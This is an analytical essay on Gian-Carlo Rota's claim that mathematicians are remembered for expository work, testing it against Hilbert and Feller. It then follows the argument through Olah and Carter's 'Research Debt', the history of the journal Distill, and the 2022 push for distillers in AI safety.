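# Rota's lesson on expository writing as an argument for distillation in AI safety

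## What Rota claimed, and whether Hilbert and Feller bear it out

Expository work is writing that explains or organises known results, such as a textbook, a survey or a tutorial. Universities hire and promote mostly on research papers, which report new results. But in 1996 Gian-Carlo Rota (1932–1999), a mathematician and philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told an audience of colleagues, "You are more likely to be remembered by your expository work."

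A version of this thought has since reached AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people there want more researchers to take up distillation, which means reworking research so that it is easier to understand. (Machine-learning engineers use the same word for training a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is unrelated.) Few of them cite Rota directly. They cite "Research Debt", a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, far more often. Still, Rota's lesson fits in as the first premise of a case that runs in four steps:

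1. Exposition is what people remember.
2. They remember it because they use it.
3. Researchers write too little of it.
4. So more people should make it their work.

Rota argued for the first step and commented on the second and third, but he never took the fourth. At most, he recommended that a mathematician write an expository paper "once in a while".

### The talk and the claim

The lesson comes from *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught*, a talk Rota gave at MIT on 20 April 1996 at the Rotafest, a conference in his honour. The electronic newsletter *Concerns of Young Mathematicians* published the text that August. The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed it in January 1997, though people often date that printing to 1996. Rota also included it, under the same title, as a chapter in his 1997 essay collection *Indiscrete Thoughts*.

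Rota said he would state the lessons "in order of increasing controversiality", and the one on expository writing is fourth of ten. He probably didn't mean the order seriously, since it would make "Be Prepared for Old Age" the most controversial lesson. It would also make the lesson on expository writing less controversial than his advice to write long introductions.

At least one reader did find the list controversial. In a March 1997 letter to the Notices, *Three Lessons I Wish I Had Never Been Taught by Gian-Carlo Rota*, Paul Nevai attacked the advice to publish the same result several times, to stop worrying about mistakes and to give lavish acknowledgments. He wanted mathematicians to publish only definitive versions and to stop feeding the "information junkyard". That complaint could almost apply to exposition, since a survey also reprints known results. But Nevai did not criticize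 the fourth lesson, and he thanked Rota for the other seven, though I would not treat his thanks as strong evidence that he agreed with them.

They begin "I would like to sincerely thank Professor Gian-Carlo Rota", one paragraph after Nevai tells readers never to write a sentence of that form. A hostile reader did not comment on the lesson, which is weaker support for it than agreement would be.

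Rota claimed only that a mathematician is more likely to be remembered for their expository work than for their research. The claim doesn't cover people who only explain. It is also about what gets remembered, not what is valuable. Mathematicians can forget who proved a lemma they rely on every day, and they can fondly remember a book that misled them.

"Remembered" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people still read a text, or only that they use a name attached to a theorem or object. Rota switches between these senses without saying so, and whether his two main examples support his claim depends on which one he means.

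### Hilbert's three books

David Hilbert (1862–1943) worked at Göttingen and was among the leading mathematicians of his time. Rota grants that people associate Hilbert with a few great theorems, but says they more often remember him for three largely expository books.

In 1893 the German Mathematical Society asked Hilbert and his friend Hermann Minkowski to survey number theory within two years. Minkowski soon withdrew, and Hilbert finished his part, on algebraic number theory, in April 1897. Known as the *Zahlbericht*, or "number report", it runs to more than 370 pages. Hans Freudenthal, in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *David Hilbert* (2008), writes that for half a century it was the bible of everyone who learned the subject. Hermann Weyl, later a famous mathematician, took it home after his first year at Göttingen and worked through it over the summer, with no earlier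 training in number theory. His experience illustrates the second step of the argument, because he remembered the book for what he had learned from it.

The *Zahlbericht* also supplies a better example than any Rota gave. "Hilbert's Theorem 90" concerns a field of numbers whose symmetries, relative to a smaller field, all come from repeating a single one, σ. If the product of a number's images under all these symmetries is 1, then the number has the form b/σ(b). For example, take the numbers x + yi with x and y rational, where σ turns i into −i. The product is then x² + y². It equals 1 for (3 + 4i)/5, which can be written as (2 + i)/(2 − i). Ernst Kummer published this result in 1855. It bears Hilbert's name because it is the ninetieth theorem in his survey, and mathematicians often extend the name to a more general theorem of Emmy Noether's from 1933. Hilbert's name is therefore attached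 to both an earlier result and a later one because of a single survey, which supports Rota's claim a good deal.

Later number theorists harshly criticized the book, as Franz Lemmermeyer and Norbert Schappacher discuss in their introduction to the 1998 English edition. André Weil thought that more than half of it was little more than an account of Kummer's work, with inessential improvements. Emil Artin, in a remark published secondhand, held that it had delayed algebraic number theory by decades. Neither criticism undermines Rota's claim. Weil's supports it, because he describes the famous book as mostly exposition. Artin's concerns the book's value, and the book could not have delayed the field without being very well known.

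Praise for the *Zahlbericht* is harder to reconcile with Rota's claim. Freudenthal calls it "infinitely more than a report": Hilbert reshaped the proofs, reorganised the subject around new ideas and laid the groundwork for class field theory, a large part of twentieth-century number theory. If that is right, some of the book's fame comes from new mathematics rather than exposition.

*Foundations of Geometry* (1899) is the clearest of the three cases. Rota says that it contains little original work and mostly collects the results of others, among them Moritz Pasch and several Italians. Freudenthal largely agrees. Pasch had published a logically complete set of axioms in 1882, and Gino Fano had stated the idea that axioms define their own terms more explicitly than Hilbert would. Almost all the results in the book would have been discovered without it. Yet it reached a ninth edition in 1962,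 and Freudenthal reckons that more people read it than any of Hilbert's other works. He credits Hilbert with surpassing his predecessors in one technique, using algebraic models to show that one axiom does not follow from the rest. He also thinks that the field has moved on and that the book is now a historical document.

Rota is wrong about Hilbert's book on integral equations (equations whose unknown function appears under an integral sign). He describes it as a textbook, in large part expository, that leans on the work of Ernst Hellinger and others. But according to *The Establishment of Functional Analysis* (Birkhoff and Kreyszig, 1984), the 1912 book reprints six research papers that Hilbert had published between 1904 and 1910, with a 20-page summary and an added chapter on gases.

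Much in those papers was new. Hilbert replaced the integral with a finite sum, which turns the equation into n ordinary linear equations, and then proved that he could let n go to infinity. For symmetric kernels, those with k(s,t) = k(t,s), this gave him an infinite version of the standard algebraic theorem that turns a quadratic form into a sum of squares. In 1906 he built a theory of quadratic forms in infinitely many variables. Landsman (2019), in *Quantum theory and functional analysis*, quotes the mathematician Jean Dieudonné's verdict that the 1906 paper deserves to be called the first in functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces of functions.

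Hilbert did build on other people's work, as is normal in research. *The Bolyai Prize. II*, a prize report from 1911, describes him as perfecting a theory whose foundations others had laid, and he opens by proving again some results of the Swedish mathematician Ivar Fredholm. But Hellinger mostly built on Hilbert, not the reverse. He was Hilbert's doctoral student, and in 1909 he solved a problem that Birkhoff and Kreyszig say Hilbert's theory had left open. Hellinger is not forgotten either. Statisticians still use the "Hellinger distance" between two probability distributions, which goes back to the same 1909 work.

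Rota adds that Marshall Stone and John von Neumann introduced the term "Hilbert space" in recognition of this textbook, but Landsman finds the term in a 1908 work by Arthur Schönflies, four years before the textbook was published. Frigyes Riesz used a French form in 1913, and von Neumann gave the term its modern, abstract meaning in 1927. Von Neumann already called the name customary then. *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics. Annotated Translations* (2024) describes this as puzzling, since Hilbert never used the name in his papers on the subject. It suggests that "Schmidt–Kowalewski" would be more accurate, because Erhard Schmidt gave the first explicit definition of such a space in 1908 and credited the geometrical picture to Gerhard Kowalewski. Rota is right that Hilbert coined "spectrum", about twenty years before physicists needed it.

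So the most famous use of Hilbert's name, "Hilbert space", comes from original research, his papers on integral equations. Freudenthal judges these to be probably the least studied and most obsolete papers that Hilbert wrote. Rota's claim therefore holds if being remembered means being read, because *Foundations of Geometry* is read far more than they are, but "Hilbert space" is strong evidence against it if being remembered means having one's name used.

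Forgotten research can also come back into use. Rota remarks in his next lesson that mathematicians have completely forgotten some of Hilbert's beautiful results in invariant theory, Hilbert's first field. Freudenthal gives the history of one such result, about chains of relations between polynomials. No textbook mentioned it for half a century, until homological algebra, a newer branch of mathematics, revived it. Someone checking Rota's claim in 1930 would have counted that theorem as lost.

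### Feller, phenomenology and Rota's own fame

William Feller (1906–1970) wrote the two-volume *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, which Rota calls the most successful treatise on probability ever written. Rota also says that few probabilists could cite more than a couple of Feller's research papers, though he offers this as an impression, without a survey to support it.

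That may well be true, but probabilists use Feller's name for his research all the time. A "Feller process" is a standard type of random process. The Lindeberg–Feller theorem gives a condition for a suitably scaled sum of many independent random quantities to approach the bell curve. Jarl Lindeberg showed in 1922 that the condition is sufficient, and Feller showed in 1935 that it is also necessary, as long as no single quantity dominates the sum. If naming something after a mathematician is a way of remembering him, both examples count against Rota, and I see no good reason to exclude names, since Rota uses "Hilbert space" as evidence. This leaves him with the narrower point that people read Feller's treatise, not his papers.

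Rota's remaining example is his own. He sometimes published in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that Edmund Husserl founded, and at a meeting someone rudely told him that everything in his first paper was well known. This happened more than once. He then published what was essentially an update of a few paragraphs of Husserl with examples added, and a prominent phenomenologist rushed up to praise its novel and original ideas. The story is about how colleagues received a paper at the next conference, so it is little evidence of what anyone remembers decades later. It is better evidence for the third step, that researchers write too little exposition. By Rota's account, phenomenologists were by tradition never supposed to give examples, so a few were enough to make old material look new.

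The University of Oklahoma slides *Gian-Carlo Rota (1932-1999)* argue that Rota's own reputation follows his rule. They list more than 150 articles, 46 doctoral students, two journals he founded and the 1988 Steele Prize, then note that quite a few mathematicians with similar records are unknown outside their specialities. The slides attribute the difference to his essays. This seems partly right, but many of those essays are opinion, reminiscence and rude book reviews. They made Rota famous as a writer, which is not quite the same as being remembered for explaining known results. His research is also still remembered. Today in Science History's *Gian-Carlo Rota Quotes* introduces him as the man who brought combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, out of obscurity.

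The slides also reproduce a passage in which Rota divides mathematicians into problem solvers and theorizers. He says problem solvers want to be first to prove a result correctly, lose interest in a problem once it is solved, and look down on exposition. If so, a profession that rewards problem solvers would get little exposition, however useful it was. Rota gives no figures for this either.

### The missing base rate

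Rota returned to the subject in a second list, *Ten lessons for the survival of a mathematics department* (1997), written as a warning to a colleague who believed that mathematicians were safe as long as they kept proving deep theorems. *G.-C. Rota's Indiscretions* (Vorobey, 1998), a mailing-list post, gives "Write expository papers" as the sixth item. Here Rota argues that exposition benefits the whole field. Physicists and engineers want the results of pure mathematics, and if mathematicians do not explain them in language that outsiders understand, those outsiders will eventually stop paying. He also passes on a teacher's remark that the author of a research paper fears the result is already known, while the author of an expository paper discovers that nothing is known.

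As his most general evidence, Rota says in the same lesson that at least half of the most influential mathematical writings of the last hundred years would have to count as expository.

If that is true, it gives the share of influential works that are expository. An author deciding what to write needs to know the share of expository works that become influential. That depends on how many expository works were written, which Rota doesn't say. His examples have the same gap, because everyone already remembers Hilbert and Feller.

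As an invented example, suppose mathematicians produce 1,000 expository works and 9,000 research works, and people later remember 50 of each. Half of the remembered works are then expository, as Rota says. An expository work has a 5% chance of being remembered, about nine times the 0.56% chance of a research work.

Now split the same invented works by who wrote them.

| Author | Expository works remembered | Research works remembered |
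|---|---|---|
| Eminent | 48 of 400 (12%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Everyone else | 2 of 600 (0.33%) | 10 of 8,000 (0.125%) |
| All | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 9,000 (0.56%) |

Within each group, the advantage of expository work drops to about threefold. The rest of the ninefold gap arose because eminent authors wrote 40% of the expository works but only 11% of the research, and people remember eminent authors more often whatever they write. The assumption behind this split is plausible. Hilbert's research, for example, got him the job of writing the *Zahlbericht*, a survey that the German Mathematical Society commissioned at a meeting where, according to Freudenthal, he had just presented new proofs in number theory.

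Rota's claim holds on these figures. It compares an author's expository work with the same author's research, and the expository work is more likely to be remembered in both rows. But the figures don't suggest that exposition can substitute for eminence. A little-known author of an expository work has 1 chance in 300 of being remembered for it, against roughly 1 in 8 for an eminent author, and all of Rota's examples come from the top row, that of eminent authors.

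Rota leaves out the time it takes to write a survey. In the table, a little-known author's research paper has 1 chance in 800. If a survey takes as long to write as three papers, the three papers together have about 1 chance in 267, slightly better than the survey's 1 in 300. The society had asked Hilbert for his report within two years, and he took more than three.

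## "Research Debt" and the journal Distill, 2017 to 2021

Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher at Google Brain, wrote a blog that mostly explained other people's results. By March 2017, people had read its articles more than two million times, and university courses used some of them as standard references. But in a post that month, Olah (2017) admitted that explaining felt secondary in a field called research, and that his work often felt "illegitimate". He wrote that the idea of research debt was his response to these insecurities.

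Two days later he set the idea out in *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). Olah wrote most of the essay, and Shan Carter, a colleague at Google Brain, illustrated it. The essay is partly a defence of Olah's own job, which is a reason to check its reasoning, and much of the checking takes only arithmetic.

### The cost argument

Olah and Carter compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. People treat the climb as a rite of passage, but the authors think it could be far easier, because good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would work like staircases. They call the missing work research debt, after technical debt, the programmers' term for code that someone writes quickly and everyone pays for later. The discussion site LessWrong reproduces their list of its four forms:

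- **Poor exposition:** nobody has explained an important idea well, so each learner has to struggle through it.
- **Undigested ideas:** an idea is still rough, because nobody has found the analogies and language that would make it easy.
- **Bad abstractions and notation:** a field gets stuck with its first formalism. One of their examples is the convention that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge.
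- **Noise:** there are too many papers and no easy way to filter them. Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly in this form.

More expository writing of the kind Rota had in mind would directly fix only the first kind of debt that "Research Debt" lists, poor exposition. A textbook can explain bad notation clearly without replacing it. A survey can add to the noise unless people read it instead of the papers it covers.

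The central concept of *Research Debt* is interpretive labor, the effort needed to get an idea across. The paper cites the anthropologist David Graeber, who had used the term for the work that people with little power do to understand people with more. In *Research Debt*, the work is split between an explainer and a reader, who has to supply whatever effort the explainer skips. It hardly matters who does the work when there is one reader, but when there are many, the explainer can do it once instead of leaving each reader to do it separately.

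"Research Debt" gives a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose N researchers all want to understand each other. Each puts an amount of effort *a* into explaining their own work, however many colleagues they have, and an amount *b* into understanding each colleague's. The effort per researcher is then roughly *a* + *b*N, which the footnote writes as O(*a* + *b*N). (O-notation describes how fast a quantity grows and ignores constants, so strictly this is the same as O(N), and the notation hides the trade-off between *a* and *b* that matters to the argument.) Across the whole field, explaining takes *a*N and understanding takes about *b*N². Olah described these field-wide totals in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours released in August 2021, saying that the effort of explaining grows linearly with the size of a field and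 the effort of understanding grows quadratically.

In an invented example, each researcher has 500 hours a year to write up their own work and read their colleagues'. If writing takes 20 hours and reading takes 4 hours per colleague, they can keep up with 120 colleagues. If everyone spent 40 hours on writing and this halved the reading time, they could keep up with 230. Olah and Carter think that when a field grows too large for its members to keep up with, they specialize and stop following each other. The example overstates the burden, since no one tries to read everything, but it seems right that more effort on writing would let researchers follow more colleagues.

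In their best-known and simpler example, Olah's average post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save humanity 30 hours (100,000 seconds is about 28 hours).

That alone would not have made up for the time Olah spent writing, which by his own account was 50 to 200 hours for most of his articles. To do so, an article had to save each reader about 2 to 7 seconds, which is still almost nothing. With 1,000 readers, it would have to save each one 3 to 12 minutes, and with 100 readers, between half an hour and two hours. A good explanation of a hard paper could plausibly do that. So the argument holds for far smaller audiences than Olah's, as long as the readers would otherwise have learned the same thing more slowly.

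If good explainers need the skills of good researchers, as "Research Debt" insists, then explaining takes time they could have spent on valuable research. The time they save readers has to be worth more than that research, and Olah and Carter don't attempt the comparison.

Readership is also very uneven. Olah told 80,000 Hours that an explanation becomes much more valuable once it is better than every existing one, because it becomes the default that everybody reads. His own most-read piece is a tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences such as text, with several million reads. He said this sometimes made him "a little bit sad". The tutorial's popularity fits Rota's claim, at least if being remembered means being read. But if the best explanation of a topic gets most of the readers, people who write other explanations of it cannot count on a multiplier of a million.

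### Why so few people distil

Olah and Carter argue that good explanations often transform an idea rather than just polish it, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that a field cannot leave distillation to less skilled non-experts, or to a single textbook author, who would have too many ideas to refine from scratch.

"Research Debt" argues that researchers do so little distillation mainly because they do not find it worthwhile to take energy away from getting results. It also considers the cynical explanation that some people want their work to look difficult, but treats this as a minor factor. Many people would like to distil, according to the essay, but they have no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. It says the underlying problem is that colleagues do not see distillation as a real research contribution.

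Rota had appealed to the author's reputation, whereas Olah and Carter appeal to the reader's time and the health of the field. The two arguments are in slight tension, because if exposition brought fame, ambitious researchers would already have a selfish reason to write it. Timing probably reconciles them, since Rota was talking about what people remember decades later, and a hiring committee decides this year.

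Nothing suggests that Olah and Carter were building on Rota. Their 22 references include the mathematician William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* but nothing by Rota. Olah saw in Thurston's essay a harm that a count of seconds saved would miss. He told 80,000 Hours that someone can kill a field by getting all its easy results and explaining none of them. Newcomers then get no credit for redoing the results and cannot understand them well enough to go further.

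### What Distill tried

Olah and Carter launched the journal *Distill* on 20 March 2017 as a remedy for research debt. Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, announced it in *Distill* the same day. The journal would publish both exposition and original research on machine learning, ideally as web pages where readers could experiment with models directly. Articles would appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get academic credit.

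Distill's main purpose was to give people academic credit for explaining research well. Olah later described it as an adaptor between unusual work and the traditional academic system. A brilliant explanation on a blog did little to help anyone get promoted, but publishing it in a peer-reviewed journal might.

The Distill Prize was legally separate from the journal. According to Distill's prize page, awards of $10,000 would come from an endowment of $125,000. Olah gave $25,000 of this, as did the foundation Open Philanthropy, which filed its grant under risks from advanced AI. According to the foundation's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, its staff hoped to encourage a culture of understanding how machine learning systems work, and to meet clear writers who might be open to thinking about the risks.

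By August 2018 the journal had published 12 papers. In an editorial update, Distill (2018) reported over a million readers, more than 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations per paper. The editors calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of journals, but conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when publishing very few.

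These figures allow a second check on whether distillation saves more time than it takes, and they suggest that Distill was an excellent use of time. Its papers averaged about 242,000 views each, so saving one second per view would save about 67 hours per paper. Distill's submission page warned that an article often took its authors 100 hours or more, and mentoring could take an editor another 20 to 80. That makes 120 to 180 hours, which a paper would recover by saving about 2 to 3 seconds per view. Even if nine views in ten taught nobody anything, the tenth would have to save less than half a minute.

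The citation average is weaker evidence about exposition because several of the first 12 papers, such as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, presented new methods. Going by Distill's contents page, Olah co-wrote seven of the 12 and Carter wrote another with Nielsen, so much of the average comes from papers by two founders who already had an audience. Rota's examples had the same problem, since Hilbert was eminent before he wrote his survey.

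The update from Distill also contains a small piece of evidence that explaining an idea can change it. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* is about momentum, a training method in which each step carries over some of the previous step's motion. On a simple bowl-shaped problem, the error splits into components that shrink at different rates. While turning this picture into an interactive diagram, Goh discovered gaps in his own thinking about momentum, which evens out the rates in surprising ways. This is only one article, chosen by the editors, but it is what Olah and Carter's account of distillation would predict.

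Other parts of the project were already in trouble. Some articles came with notebooks of live code so that readers could run experiments themselves, but only about 3% of those articles' readers opened one. The prize attracted 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long, which the editors had no good way to judge. They had not yet awarded anything, partly blamed their own perfectionism, and hoped to decide by Thanksgiving. In September 2026 the prize page still listed no winners.

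### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors wrote that they no longer believed their original theory, for two reasons. First, liberal institutions took good explanations seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in Distill did not sway conservative ones. Second, the main obstacles for authors were the effort such articles take and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill they require, not the lack of a venue.

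The editors were also exhausted. They were volunteers with other jobs, and they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article. They had to coach authors and then decide whether to reject their work, and they found both difficult. Because few people could write such articles, many came from the editors, which critics saw as corrupt. Olah co-authored 12 of the 30 entries that are not editorials. The editors stopped promising to mentor authors in 2018, but they were still burnt out three years later.

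Olah was blunter the next month, telling 80,000 Hours that "a lot of parts of the thesis were wrong". He said that even if a university treats a tutorial like a normal paper, the tutorial takes five times the effort. He said the people who write tutorials anyway do it out of passion, and he doubted that any feasible incentive would lead many others to write them.

A factor of five is a serious problem for Rota's advice too. With the invented figures used earlier to test his claim, even eminent authors would do better with research, since five papers would give them about an 18% chance of being remembered and one expository work only 12%. But Olah was thinking of elaborate Distill-style tutorials, and an ordinary survey should take less effort.

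Distill's history bears out Olah and Carter's claim in "Research Debt" that distillation is slow, skilled work that few people can do. They were probably wrong, though, that lack of recognition was the deepest obstacle. Olah now says so himself, and he is credible because he was well placed to know and had put years and his own money into the theory he was giving up. Still, the editors offered no figures on whether Distill papers helped anyone get hired, so this remains their impression.

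Distill's closure doesn't weaken the cost argument, since nobody claimed that its readers had gained too little. The problem was that academic credit turned out to be too little reward for the work of authors and volunteer editors. Olah and Carter had also asked for places to learn and reliable jobs, and Distill provided neither. A salary pays people for their hours, which academic credit does not. The closure is therefore good evidence against founding another volunteer journal, but much weaker evidence against hiring people to distil.

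### After Distill

The journal never reopened. Its editors had recommended that authors publish their own work, and Olah did. By then he had helped found the AI company Anthropic, which started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on its own website about the algorithms inside language models. The first paper was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which Olah co-wrote. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* quotes the team as saying that a Distill series, the Circuits Thread, had inspired them.

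Nanda, the new paper's second author, calls it "very long and dense and at times confusing" in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and he recorded a three-hour video to help people through it. Olah revisited the framework in newer terms in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). So a paper by one of the field's best-known explainers still left a good deal of research debt. "Research Debt" treats such debt as a natural stage for young ideas, and as a problem only if authors stop there.

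The series was still running in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asked readers to treat its notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors had worried in 2018 that high standards might stop people from sharing early results, and this informal approach solves that problem. But the posts mostly report Anthropic's own research, so they do not replace a journal that would publish a good explanation of anyone's work.

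Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, found no successor to Distill and thought that research debt was still growing. The closest thing to a successor since then is a web-based format for papers with interactive figures and videos, which the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research announced in November 2025. It gives authors a peer-reviewed venue for such work, though Distill's editors had decided that a venue was not what authors lacked most.

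Oderinwale's own proposal is to reduce the effort instead. Each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert, so Oderinwale suggests reusable interactive diagrams that researchers could embed in their own papers, much as programmers reuse code. Oderinwale concedes that building the initial collection would take a lot of work.

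## The call for distillers in AI safety from 2022

The one clear example of a direct appeal to Rota's lesson in AI safety writing is a comment on LessWrong. A reader quoted the lesson in full, with a passage from Rota's second list, under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* (2007). Yudkowsky is one of the founders of AI safety, but the post is about explaining in general. He had written an introduction to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and thought it would suit elementary schools, but his fan mail came from undergraduates, journalists and professors. He concluded that explainers should aim several levels lower than feels right to them.

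The post also contains an anecdote much like Rota's examples, in which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle told Yudkowsky that a paper he had written for outsiders became one of his most popular within his own field and his most cited. One reader guessed that this was "Secure communications over insecure channels", from 1978. But that paper ranked only eighth by citations among Merkle's papers, and it presented his own method for agreeing on a secret key in public. The guess is therefore probably wrong, and nobody can check the anecdote without the right title.

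The people who later called for distillers cited "Research Debt" instead. Less than three months after it came out, *Announcing AASAA* (2017) linked to it and proposed distilling AI safety into an online course, which would help persuade universities to teach the subject. The field had about 50 researchers, and newcomers had to learn each idea from the paper that introduced it. By 2022, people in effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, were recommending "Research Debt" to each other and suggesting distillation as a career. They argued that distillation can make research more useful. Research on how to stop a disease spreading, for example, might help nobody if health policymakers can't understand it.

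### What Wentworth asked for

John Wentworth works on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), he wrote that many technical researchers in the field explain their ideas badly, and that explaining them well slows down the research of those who can. He gave an example from his own work. After he had worked out roughly why two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent, one based on redundant information and the other on information that stays relevant at a distance, the post explaining this took him about two more months. He didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he still hadn't written a post explaining why the result was interesting.

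He wanted other people to take over some of this work and described two jobs they could do. An independent distiller picks published research and explains its motivation, its intended uses and the intuition behind the mathematics, with new examples. An adjunct distiller works directly with a researcher or small team and regularly writes up their thinking. This frees the researchers' time and lets outsiders follow unfinished work. It can also speed up the research if the distiller comes up with an example the researchers lacked.

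Wentworth expected independent distillers to struggle most with inventing examples and finding the core of an argument, and adjunct distillers with finding someone to work with. Both have to do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that the researcher spends little effort explaining it and the reader spends little effort understanding it. "Research Debt" calls this work interpretive labor.

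The post's example of an independent distiller is Rob Miles, who explains technical results on YouTube, though for a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. Its example of an adjunct distiller is Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth did not expect Xu to remain a distiller, because he believed Xu was distilling in order to do technical research later. He called that a good strategy and expected it to be common, although he thought long-term specialists would become better distillers.

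He advised people to start by choosing some research, distilling it and showing the results to a funder, such as the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. He suggested that would-be adjuncts approach researchers directly, or first distil the researchers' public work to prove themselves.

*Call For Distillers* does not promise that distillers will be remembered. The benefits go to readers and to the researchers whose ideas get explained, which makes it unclear who should pay. When someone asked Wentworth about bounties for distilling his posts, he declined because of the overhead. He pointed out that the distillations would be for everyone except him, so other people could set up the bounties.

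One reader proposed quadratic funding to deal with this. Researchers each pledge what an explainer would be worth to them, and a central fund tops up the pledges until the total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. If 25 researchers pledge $4 each, the square roots add up to 50 and the explainer gets $2,500. If one researcher pledges $100, the explainer gets $100. The rule favours work that helps many people a little, which suits distillation. But one person could draw a larger subsidy by posing as many, so the scheme needs a way to check identities.

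### How distillation might speed up research

Jonas Hallgren, who later helped run a course for distillers, described the benefit in more detail. In his model, a researcher who is stuck tries out perspectives from other parts of the field. His invented example is a researcher in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not fit any hypothesis the reasoner can hold. The researcher looks for help in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and finds seven perspectives, one of which is useful.

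Hallgren thinks distillation makes each perspective quicker to learn and clarifies what it is good for. He thinks it can also produce new perspectives, usually as open questions. He expects it to speed up both research and the supply of new researchers, but he gives no data and says he has little confidence in the probability curve he drew.

His mechanisms may differ a lot in value, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each of the seven perspectives takes two weeks to learn. A researcher who tries them in random order will need four attempts on average, or eight weeks, to reach the useful one. If distillation halves the learning time, the search takes four weeks. If it instead tells the researcher which perspective to try, the search takes two weeks. In this example, directing researchers to the right perspective saves more time than explaining every perspective better,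 so a survey might help them more than a set of rewritten papers.

### Contests, courses and a textbook

Wentworth's post inspired a group at the University of California, Berkeley to run a distillation contest for students in 2022. It drew 48 submissions from 26 universities. Five judges who worked on alignment scored them, and the organisers awarded 17 prizes. First prize went to a Berkeley student's explanation of Wentworth's "Selection Theorems", a research programme on what kinds of agent tend to arise under selection.

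The organisers and judges spent about 130 to 150 hours on the contest, or roughly three hours per entry. The lead organiser thought this was worthwhile if it brought a few more people into AI safety careers, and reported that others had already asked for the winners' names to invite them to events. After consulting Wentworth, the organiser also reported that the first-prize winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. So the contest worked partly as a talent search. The organiser said that reading the entries was helpful, but gave no figures on how many other people read them.

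Hallgren and Callum McDougall, who had won a smaller prize in the contest, launched a six-week course that September. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, the trial run would have three to five groups of three or four people. Participants would spend two weeks working out what makes a distillation helpful, three weeks writing one and a final week checking whether their theory had held up. The organisers admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great. One applicant thought it would be better to start writing in the first week and get feedback, which seems right if nobody has a theory to teach. The organisers do not appear to have published results.

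AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, announced an *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* advertised a four-day event at which participants would draft answers for the site. These programs at least put beginners' work where readers might look for it and editors could improve it.

The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook, has a steadier audience than most forum posts are likely to get. The Atlas reports that courses at the École normale supérieure in France and the University of British Columbia use it, as do training programmes such as ML4Good, some of them repeatedly. It is also closer to what Rota meant by expository work than any contest entry is.

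### Was the result any good?

A LessWrong reader who looked back on this wave of projects found some of the results great but so many "kinda meh" that they flinched at posts with "distillation" in the title. The reader thought this was because people naturally write distillations while learning a subject, before they have the skill to do it well. Each such post may be reasonable for its writer, but together they make the good ones harder to find, a kind of noise that "Research Debt" counts as debt.

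The same reader also defended Wentworth, because the post had called for distillers, not distillations. It listed demanding skills and recommended investing in them, whereas contests and training exercises don't automatically produce people who distil for a living. This defence is fair. But Wentworth had also told people that getting started was straightforward, and LessWrong's curators promoted the post partly as a way for newcomers to begin contributing, so beginners who responded by writing distillations had not misread it very badly.

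*How to get people to produce more great exposition* criticises the call more deeply. It compares four strategies: encouraging people, paying them, mentoring them and studying exposition as a science. The essay argues that almost nobody can reliably produce good explanations, which limits encouragement and money, since these work best when plenty of people can already explain well and only lack a reason to. A proof-writing course usually fixes the terrible mathematical proofs that bright students write, but no comparable course exists for explanation. The most promising strategy, according to the essay, is therefore to find out what makes explanations work, as the mathematician Tim Gowers has tried to do, with the other three in support.

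Wentworth broadly agreed in a comment on the essay. He wrote that his call had been worth making because it took little effort to write, but that it had not addressed the main bottleneck. He added that funders might still do well to pay the few great expositors, who should be unusually easy to identify because anyone can read their work. He thought the main trap was that readers may feel they understand when they don't, which they can test by using what they have learned.

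Another commenter on the essay noted that a writer who teaches well without understanding the subject will produce explanations that are popular and misleading. A funder who judges by popularity would pay for those too. A reader of Wentworth's original post suggested an easy remedy, which was to sit beside someone from the target audience and have them think aloud as they read. This shows where a reader gets lost, but an expert still has to check whether the explanation is true.

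### Should distillers be separate from researchers?

One alignment researcher doubted that distillation is a separate activity from research. Researchers also spend their time reading something, being confused and becoming less confused, though they might not write up how they did it. An explainer may also discover that the original is wrong, which is a research result. This researcher had just spent much of five months on explanatory writing, and suspected that they had learned more from writing it than any reader would from reading it.

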